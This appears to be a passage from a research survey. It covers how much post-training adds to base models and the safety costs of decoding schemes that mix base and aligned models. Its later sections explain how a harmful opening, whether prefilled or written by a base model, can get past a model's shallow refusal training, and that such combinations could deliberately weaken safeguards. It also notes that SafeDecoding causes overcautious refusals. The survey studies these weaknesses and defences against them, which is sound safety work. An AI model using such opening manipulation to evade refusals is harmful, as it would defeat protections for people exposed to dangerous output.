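In *Sparse but Critical*, the Qwen team also ran its substitution test in reverse. The trained model wrote the text, except that the base model chose the token wherever their predictions differed strongly. The table gives accuracy for both directions on two years of the AIME competition and, in brackets, the share of tokens that actually changed.

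| Test and trained version | Base alone | Base with trained model's tokens | Trained alone | Trained with base model's tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, SimpleRL | 8.2% | over 25% (3.9%) | 25.5% | under 8.3% (5.0%) |
| AIME 2024, DAPO | 8.2% | over 44% (7.8%) | 44.8% | under 8.5% (10.1%) |
| AIME 2025, SimpleRL | 5.3% | over 14% (1.5%) | 12.7% | under 4% (4.7%) |
| AIME 2025, DAPO | 5.0% | over 33% (6.5%) | 32.0% | under 4.5% (9.9%) |

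Replacing between 1.5% and 7.8% of the base model's tokens with the trained model's was enough to match the trained model or slightly beat it. Replacing 5% to 10% of the trained model's tokens with the base model's removed the benefit of training. The second result is weaker evidence about where the ability lies, because a few bad steps can ruin any solution. Still, the base model's substitutes were mostly reasonable words, which shows how sensitive these solutions are to small changes.

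It also matters which tokens are replaced. *On the Direction of RLVR Updates for LLM Reasoning* compares several ways of choosing them on AIME 2024. The best method replaced the base model's tokens whose probability had dropped sharply in training, and it matched the trained models' performance by replacing about 10% of tokens. Choosing tokens by how much the two models' predictions differed, or by how uncertain the base model was, required more replacements, and random replacement improved performance much more slowly.

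Shen and colleagues had the 8B reasoning model write single tokens for two much smaller base models wherever its predictions differed unusually sharply from the base model's. The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics tests.

| Base model | Alone | Smaller share replaced | Larger share replaced | Reasoning model of the same size | 8B helper alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 13.0 | 29.1 (4%) | 52.4 (13%) | 43.4 | 78.1 |
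| Qwen3-1.7B | 30.8 | 43.6 (6%) | 62.1 (16%) | 64.1 | 78.1 |

Their headline figures are higher because they count a problem as solved if at least one of eight attempts is correct. By that measure, the replacements recovered 76% to 157% of the gap between each base model and the reasoning model of the same size.

The 157% result is a reason for caution about the hypothesis. With 13% of its tokens replaced, the smallest base model beat the reasoning model of its own size, so the replacement tokens probably added more than training at that size would have brought out. They came from a helper about 13 times as large and brought some of its ability with them. A smaller test avoided this difference in size by pairing the base model Llama-3.1-8B with a helper of the same size, also a reasoning model. Replacing about 20% of tokens then recovered about 91% of the gap.

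Shen and colleagues also tested whether a good opening would be enough, but in their tests the guidance had to continue well past it. When the 8B model wrote an opening equal to a quarter of the tokens, the 0.6B model averaged 25.7, less than with only 4% of tokens chosen by disagreement. Replacing a random quarter of the tokens gave 26.4. By a rough automatic classification, planning words made up a third of the chosen tokens but only 1.9% of the base model's own text. In one example, the helper inserted words such as "Wait" and "check" partway through, and the base model then reread an ambiguous clause in the problem.

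### How much ability training adds

The strongest evidence that a base model already has the necessary skills comes from methods that insert no tokens. Venhoff and colleagues' steering method closed most of the gap between the base model and models trained with reinforcement learning. It needed only 5 to 15 learned directions in the base model's internal activations, each for one kind of reasoning step, which is too few to carry the answers to particular problems.

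Control tests on two of those models support this interpretation. The full method recovered about 77% of the gap on two mathematics tests. Steering towards a randomly chosen kind of step recovered only 20% to 28%, and random directions of the same strength made the base model worse. The base model seems able to carry out the steps, but it needs the trained model to indicate which one to take and when.

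The method did much worse for models trained to imitate another model's solutions. It barely helped the two smallest base models, and helped the 14B and 32B ones more. Venhoff and colleagues suggest that imitation teaches new kinds of steps, and that larger base models can already perform more of them. They acknowledge that their method may also be worse at finding the right directions for these models.

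*Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) challenges the claim about ability more directly. When the researchers tuned models on growing numbers of examples, style and formatting improved within about 100 examples, but reasoning kept improving with more. After 100 examples, a model's answers could look as if it had learned the task and still be wrong. This is a reason for caution about evidence like LIMA's, because people who compare answers may notice the improvement in style first. However, steady improvement with more data doesn't prove that the ability is new, since the model may be learning to use an existing skill more reliably.

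### Attempts at a precise definition

Much of the disagreement comes from the word "superficial". Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, define superficial knowledge as whatever a model can learn by changing only its last layer, which turns the network's internal representation of the text into logits. They trained this layer in two Llama-2 base models to imitate the chat versions' predictions and left everything else unchanged.

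The new layer reproduced all of the chat models' improvement on tests of toxic and harmful answers, 78% of their improvement on TruthfulQA, but only 58% on arithmetic word problems. It matched the chat model's predictions almost exactly over the first ten tokens of an answer and less well later. In one example, the modified base model laid out its working and gave the correct cost of three kinds of pastry, but then added 204, 160 and 330 to get 894 instead of 694.

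This is the most direct evidence on whether alignment can be separated from the rest of a model. Chen and colleagues also reattached the change to a model whose alignment had been damaged, which restored 88% of the effect without lowering the model's general-knowledge score. But the layer takes one model's internal representations as input, so it doesn't work directly in another model. Proxy-tuning's logit offset does transfer between models, and it shows a similar split, carrying over most of the chat style but only about half of the arithmetic gain at 70B. Alignment is harder to separate by position in image models, because reward tuning through the last steps alone also changes what the network does in the early ones.

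Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, offer a definition that doesn't depend on one part of the network. They measure how much information someone has to add to a pretrained model to reach a given score on a task:

$$C(T_\delta\mid\theta)=\min_P\big\{\operatorname{len}(P):\operatorname{score}_T(P_\theta)\ge\delta\big\}.$$

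Here $T$ is the task, $\delta$ is the target score, and $P_\theta$ is a program that can use the model's weights $\theta$. The program may contain a prompt, compressed training examples or a small adapter. The hypothesis is that many difficult tasks need only a short program once a pretrained model is available.

No method can calculate the shortest program, so Vergara-Browne and colleagues report the shortest ones they found. A program of 4,358 bits (about 545 bytes) raised Olmo 3 32B's score on GSM8K to 72.2%. Without help, the pretrained models they tested scored between 2.6% and 29.6%. A 151-kilobyte program raised the score to 78.4%, and much longer programs hardly improved on that.

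They use the definition to answer both earlier criticisms. Because the definition includes a target score, the hypothesis can hold for one score and fail for a higher one, so it is compatible with reasoning that keeps improving as data grows. They also find that retraining only the last layer gives neither short programs nor high scores, so the arithmetic that Chen and colleagues' method missed may still be easy to add in another way.

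Their results also show how much the developers' later training contributes. For the pretrained SmolLM3, a 3B model, the best program reached 58.4% on GSM8K, even with no practical limit on its length. After the developers' full training, the best score was 82.8%. For Olmo 3 7B, reaching the best score took a program of about 625 kilobytes before that training, whereas afterwards programs longer than about 1.25 kilobytes made little difference. Vergara-Browne and colleagues emphasise the effect seen in Olmo, that training makes existing performance easier to reach. But the 24-point rise in SmolLM3's best score suggests that training added ability too, although this comparison is confounded because the developers' training data included examples for GSM8K.

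The definition counts the length of the finished program but not the data, computing time or searching needed to find it, so a short program can still be hard to find. It also sets no threshold for how short the program must be or how high it must score, so the hypothesis can be measured for each task but is nearly impossible to refute in general.

### Good answers and good values

Almost all of this evidence concerns whether answers are correct, helpful or well presented. Vergara-Browne and colleagues call models "adapted" to a task instead of "aligned", to avoid confusion with AI safety research. Evidence that a model needs little training to follow instructions shows little about how much training it would need to acquire particular values or goals.

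Calling the changed tokens "stylistic" obscures this difference. Those that Lin and colleagues list include "cannot" and "sorry", which often begin a refusal, and one such word can determine whether a model helps with a dangerous request.

Training can also improve a model's answers while making it less safe. Only 13 of LIMA's 1,000 examples paired a harmful or malicious request with a full or partial refusal, and the tuned model responded safely to 6 of 10 malicious test prompts. When Chen and colleagues applied LIMA's approach to Llama-2-7B, its accuracy on arithmetic rose from 3.7% to 5.8%, but its average harm score on dangerous requests also rose, from 3.84 to 4.63. The chat model's score was 1.00.

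With URIAL's prompt, the same base model's harm score fell to 1.29, so a base model can behave much like a careful assistant when it has examples to follow. Models with many different goals could give the same careful answer to a single request. They would behave differently only in situations where their goals call for different actions, and tests of answer quality rarely include such situations.

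## What the schemes cost in safety

A base model has not been trained to refuse dangerous requests, and every scheme that uses one lets it write or influence part of the answer. The aligned model may keep the combination safe, or the base model may undo the aligned model's training. Few of the experiments tested this, and those that did used quite different benchmarks.

### Toxic text, safety ratings and refusals

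The clearest success is proxy-tuning on ToxiGen, a test that gives a model a list of hateful statements about a group of people and passes it if it doesn't add to the list. Liu and colleagues found that the 13B Llama-2 base model wrote toxic text for 70.4% of the prompts and the 70B base model for 67.4%. Adding the offset from the 7B chat model cut these figures to 0.1% and 0.0%. In their example, the base model adds another insult, while the proxy-tuned model objects to the statements and defends the people they describe.

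The 7B chat model also scored 0.0% on its own, so the result shows that a small model's caution can transfer to a base model ten times its size. It doesn't show how reliable that caution is, because Liu and colleagues always took the most likely token, which gives one fixed answer per prompt. A model that refuses only 60% of the time under random sampling could pass such a test every time.

Fei and colleagues tested nudging on the safety prompts in just-eval-instruct, a collection of test instructions. GPT-4o rated each answer from 1, for promoting harm or giving dangerous instructions, to 5, for not going along with the request at all. Nudged models scored well above their base models. For these tests and the open-ended requests, Fei and colleagues used a slightly higher threshold than in the main experiments for two of the three model families, so the aligned model took over more often.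 The average rating also doesn't show how often answers were dangerous, which matters more for safety than how safe the typical answer was.

CocoNot tests whether a model declines requests that it shouldn't simply fulfil, such as dangerous, incomplete or impossible ones. Feng and colleagues used it to test Switch Generation and its rivals. The table gives the percentage of CocoNot requests that each model or combination declined, and its scores on two multiple-choice tests.

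| Model or combination | CocoNot | TruthfulQA | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 11.9 | 10.4 | 5.1 |
| Fine-tuned | 64.0 | 30.6 | 13.1 |
| Aligned | 53.1 | 29.0 | 10.4 |
| Logit merging (equal weights) | 16.7 | 9.1 | 1.5 |
| Proxy-tuning | 7.3 | 2.8 | 1.4 |
| Greedy soup (weight merging) | 66.0 | 33.1 | 12.7 |

Switch Generation beat all of these on CocoNot. Feng and colleagues mark its lead as significant at the 1% level. With 1,000 test requests, that requires a lead of about five points, so its score was probably 71 or higher. This is the best evidence that a combination can include a base model and still decline requests. However, the switcher's training included CocoNot scores, so it had learned to pick the models whose segments led to refusals. Training only on creative writing or factual recall would not reward those choices.

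A program scored the answers by searching for typical refusal phrases, which makes the results harder to interpret. Rambling or irrelevant answers count as failures along with harmful ones, so the base model, which scored 11.9, didn't necessarily give harmful help with the other 88% of requests. A model that refused everything would get a perfect score.

Feng and colleagues also measured safety in their later *MoCo* experiments, as the average of CocoNot and TruthfulQA scores. With three models tuned on different data, Switch Generation scored 0.652, nudging 0.583 and the best single model 0.586. With aligned models from three developers, Switch Generation scored 0.521, nudging 0.508 and the best single model 0.495. Neither set of models included a base model, so these results show only that switching between tuned models did little or no harm on this measure.

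### Why proxy-tuning did well in one study and badly in another

Proxy-tuning nearly eliminated toxic text in one study, but in Feng and colleagues' study it refused fewer requests than the base model. The results probably differ mainly because Feng and colleagues' version extrapolated beyond an already tuned model, instead of applying the offset between a small tuned model and its untuned version to a large base model. Such extrapolation can produce degenerate text.

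The other columns of the table suggest that this happened. Feng and colleagues ran TruthfulQA as a multiple-choice test, and their version of proxy-tuning scored 2.8%, far below random guessing. It did almost as badly on MMLU-Pro. A combination that can't reliably pick one of the listed answers may also fail to write a recognisable refusal, so proxy-tuning's 7.3 on CocoNot is weak evidence that it complied with dangerous requests. The same applies to logit merging, which scored 16.7 on CocoNot and 1.5 on MMLU-Pro.

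In *MoCo*, a similar formula applied to three tuned models scored 0.602 for safety, slightly above the best single model, so adding and subtracting predictions doesn't necessarily make a combination unsafe.

The tuned models also differed in caution. Llama-2-7B-chat is very cautious, whereas the aligned model in the Switch Generation experiments declined only 53.1% of CocoNot requests, fewer than before its preference training. An offset can transfer only the caution that the tuned model has. The benchmarks also test different behaviour, since a model can pass ToxiGen with any harmless text but must explicitly refuse to pass CocoNot. Running the original form of proxy-tuning on CocoNot would help separate these explanations.

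### Refusals depend on the first few words

A combination's safety depends heavily on which model writes the opening. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) compared aligned models with their base versions on harmful answers to 330 dangerous requests. The KL divergence between the two models' predictions was much larger over the first few tokens than later in the answer, because safety training had changed how the models began but little of what came after.

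The refusals nearly always opened with the same few words. Llama-2-7B-Chat began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" for 96.1% of the requests, and the aligned Gemma-7B began with "I am unable" for 96.7%. Qi and colleagues therefore gave base models the first words of a refusal and let them write the rest. The table shows the percentage of answers that GPT-4 judged harmful.

| Opening supplied | Llama-2-7B base | Gemma-7B base |
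|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6 | 85.4 |
| "I apologize" | 14.4 | 14.1 |
| "I am unable" | 8.1 | 3.9 |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1 | 1.0 |

Without any added opening words, the aligned versions gave harmful answers to 0% and 2.1% of the requests, so five words were enough to make each base model about as safe as its aligned version on this test. Qi and colleagues explain that text that begins with a refusal rarely goes on to comply, a pattern base models already learn in pretraining. This fits the superficial alignment hypothesis closely, but it also shows that whether a model refuses or gives a harmful answer can depend on a few opening words.

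A harmful opening can also lead an aligned model to give a harmful answer. As aligned models were given longer openings from harmful replies, their rate of harmful answers rose from near zero to over 50%. An aligned model that takes over from a base model therefore can't be relied on to correct a harmful answer.

Qi and colleagues trace this weakness to training. People who write example answers don't normally comply with a dangerous request for a few sentences and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, a model that has learned to refuse at the start almost never produces a harmful opening, so it has little chance to learn to recover from one. This is an instance of the general difficulty of continuing another model's draft, but the consequences here are more serious.

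One remedy that would suit a model meant to receive handovers is to add training examples that begin with a harmful answer and then switch to a refusal. In tests, this made the model's safety training affect later tokens and often made that training harder to get around.

The evidence on openings comes from small, old models, and some newer models may be trained differently. But *ShallowDefend* (2026) still describes current safety training as concentrated in the first few output tokens. Its own method has the model write an assessment of the request and then an explicit decision before it answers. The difference from the untrained model is then spread across the assessment, peaks around the decision and gradually disappears afterwards. With a model like this, a handover after the first few words would be too early, because it would come before the decision on whether to refuse.

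### When the base model writes the opening

An invented example shows how much a few base-model openings can matter. Suppose an aligned model starts to comply with a certain harmful request 1% of the time and its base model does so 90% of the time. If a router lets the base model write the opening of 30% of answers, the combination starts to comply with probability

$$0.3\times0.90+0.7\times0.01=0.277.$$

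The combined compliance rate is 27.7%, almost 28 times the aligned model's rate. Improving the aligned model would hardly help, because the combined rate would still be 27% even if the aligned model never complied. The combined rate would stay below 2% only if the base model wrote the opening of no more than about 1.1% of answers.

If the opening is a simple choice between complying and refusing, blending the models' logits takes a weighted geometric mean of their odds. The base model's odds of complying are 9 to 1 and the aligned model's are 1 to 99. With 30% of the weight on the base model, the blend starts to comply 7% of the time, and with equal weights 23% of the time. The aligned model's high confidence in refusing pulls the blend towards refusal, whereas under hard switching it has no effect on tokens the base model generates.

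Real answers involve more than a single two-way choice, so this advantage may not hold in practice. On CocoNot, logit merging scored closer to the base model than to either tuned model, although broken text probably explains some of that.

The 27.7% also measures how often the opening is bad, not how often the full answer is harmful. The aligned model might still recover after a handover, and a base model that begins to comply might write something useless. But an answer that begins with a refusal could later turn harmful if the base model continues it.

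The schemes expose the opening to very different degrees:

- **Switch Generation** has the aligned model write the first 50 tokens. *Beyond Surface Alignment*, in this case a 2025 paper on how models refuse, cites evidence that refusals typically show their first refusal word within 20 tokens. The first segment should therefore usually be long enough to contain one.
- **Weak-to-strong decoding** also starts with the aligned model. A refusal consists largely of set phrases, which the base model finds easy to predict, so it would probably take over soon after the refusal began. The experiments by Qi and colleagues suggest that it would usually continue refusing. The scheme's high scores on HH-RLHF are consistent with this, but they mix helpfulness with harmlessness.
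- **Nudging** probably owes much of its improvement in safety to the base model often being unsure how to begin an answer. If the base model is confident about a harmful opening, however, the aligned model never gets the chance to refuse.
- **BACo** guarantees the aligned model only the first token. A token such as "I" commits an answer to very little, and even "I apologize" left about 14% of the base models' answers harmful. BACo's best router also uses the base model most heavily near the start, where safety training has its greatest effect.

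On this reasoning, BACo is the most exposed of the four schemes, and it is the only one without safety measurements. Its low thresholds may limit the risk by having the aligned model write most of the text, but that would need testing.

### Using a handover for protection

The same dependence on the opening can make a model safer. In *SafeDecoding* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024), a safety-tuned model guides the first few tokens of an answer (two in the main illustration), and then the original model continues alone.

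They make the safety-tuned model, which they call the expert, from the original. The original model answers 36 harmful requests from 18 categories, GPT-4 keeps only the answers that refuse, and a small adapter trains on those. At each guided step, the program considers only tokens that rank highly under both models and scores each one as

$$p_{\text{original}}+\alpha\,(p_{\text{expert}}-p_{\text{original}}),$$

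then rescales the scores to sum to one. This is blending with an adjustable weight, applied to probabilities instead of logits. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) gives the official setting of $\alpha$ as 3, well into the range of extrapolation.

Suppose the original model gives "Sure" a probability of 80% and "Sorry" 5%, while the expert gives them 60% and 25%. With $\alpha=3$, "Sure" scores $0.80-0.60=0.20$ and "Sorry" scores $0.05+0.60=0.65$. If these are the only two candidates, the combination refuses 76% of the time, even though the expert alone would comply more often than refuse. The method amplifies the changes from safety tuning, much as DeRa with a weight above 1 amplifies those from preference tuning.

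This works because refusal words remain among the likely tokens even when an attacker's prompt makes a compliant opening the most likely. Xu and colleagues guide only the first few tokens because guiding the whole answer could make the model too cautious with ordinary users and would require running both models throughout.

The SafeDecoding paper tested five models against six kinds of attack. Attacks succeeded much less often with SafeDecoding than with the six other defences tested, and the models remained helpful on ordinary requests. Most were chat models, but one was uncensored, and that model provides the closest test of having a base model continue after a safe opening.

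Later tests are less favourable about the side effects. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* applied SafeDecoding to the first two tokens of answers from Llama-3.1-8B. SafeDecoding refused about 63% of the prompts in one benchmark group, all of which the model answered when it always chose the most likely token. These refusals are an improvement if the prompts were harmful, but overcautious if they were harmless. Guiding just two tokens also protected the model's normal refusals from the added randomness of sampling at a temperature of 2, about as well as the paper's own method did.

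The slowdown is also disputed. Xu and colleagues describe the extra computation as negligible, but *SafeSpec* (2026) found that SafeDecoding and a similar method slowed Qwen3-32B to between 0.61 and 0.82 times its normal speed on reasoning tests. With *SafeSpec*'s own method, which adds a small safety classifier to speculative decoding, the same model ran 2.06 times as fast as normal and scored 96% on GSM8K, compared with 98% without the defence.

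A safe opening offers no protection if the answer goes wrong later. Wang, Zhu and Cheng (2025), in *Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding*, therefore keep the guidance running throughout the answer. Their expert is a small model trained to recover from harmful openings. It drafts tokens for a much larger model, and the program uses their disagreement as a warning. Over each block of $b$ tokens, it calculates the match ratio

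$$\beta_i=\frac{1}{b}\sum_{n\in\text{block }i} I(n),$$

where $I(n)$ is 1 if the small model drafted token $n$ and the combination of the two models accepted it, and 0 otherwise. In a test with blocks of seven tokens, the ratio was clearly different for arithmetic problems and harmful requests, especially early in the answer.

If the ratio is high, the program mostly chooses among tokens that are likely under both models, and it relies on the large model where the small model ranks the large one's best options too low. If the ratio is low, it considers the top tokens of either model, so a refusal remains possible even if only the small model ranks it highly. The program needs both modes because a single fixed rule worked badly. When a 1.1B model guided Llama-2-13B-chat, a weight strong enough to make the answers safe severely reduced accuracy on arithmetic.

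Wang and colleagues report that the adaptive method let the large model stop partway through a harmful answer, kept it helpful on ordinary requests and ran faster than the large model alone. On Vicuna, a less safe chat model, the method protected against harmful answers better than direct fine-tuning did. But the two models' predictions become more alike as an answer gets longer, so their disagreement is weakest as a warning sign late in the text. The method adjusts its threshold and weights over time to allow for this.

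A similar router could work for a base model and its aligned version. Nudging and BACo both choose between the models largely according to the base model's uncertainty, which isn't necessarily related to danger. A large disagreement between the two models at the start of an answer might be a better reason to let the aligned model write, at least on requests where safety matters more than variety.

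### Testing the combination itself

An aligned model can pass a safety test that a combination including it would fail. In the invented example, the aligned model would pass a test that allowed 2% compliance, and the combination would fail it badly. The combination's result also depends on settings that have no effect on either model alone. Raising BACo's threshold or lowering nudging's makes the base model write more of the text. A developer who lets users adjust such a setting needs to test every value they can choose, with the same random sampling that users will get.

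The BACo paper reports no safety tests and advises adding content filters. A filter can check the finished answer no matter which model wrote it, but it adds its own errors and doesn't restore the aligned model's refusals. Feng and colleagues warn that the base and fine-tuned models in Switch Generation might override the aligned model's safeguards. Fei and colleagues say they haven't thoroughly tested nudging on wider problems such as bias and conflicting human values. Someone could also deliberately use such combinations to weaken a model's safety training.

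The *ImageReFL* experiments include no safety tests either, and the risk is different for images. In combined generation, the base model will probably have laid out any unsafe content before the tuned model takes over. Starting with the tuned model instead would not necessarily help, because its reward was a prediction of which images people prefer, and a model can learn to make attractive images without learning which ones it shouldn't make. A developer who wanted safety training to govern the content would need a model tuned for safety, and would probably have to use it from the first steps.
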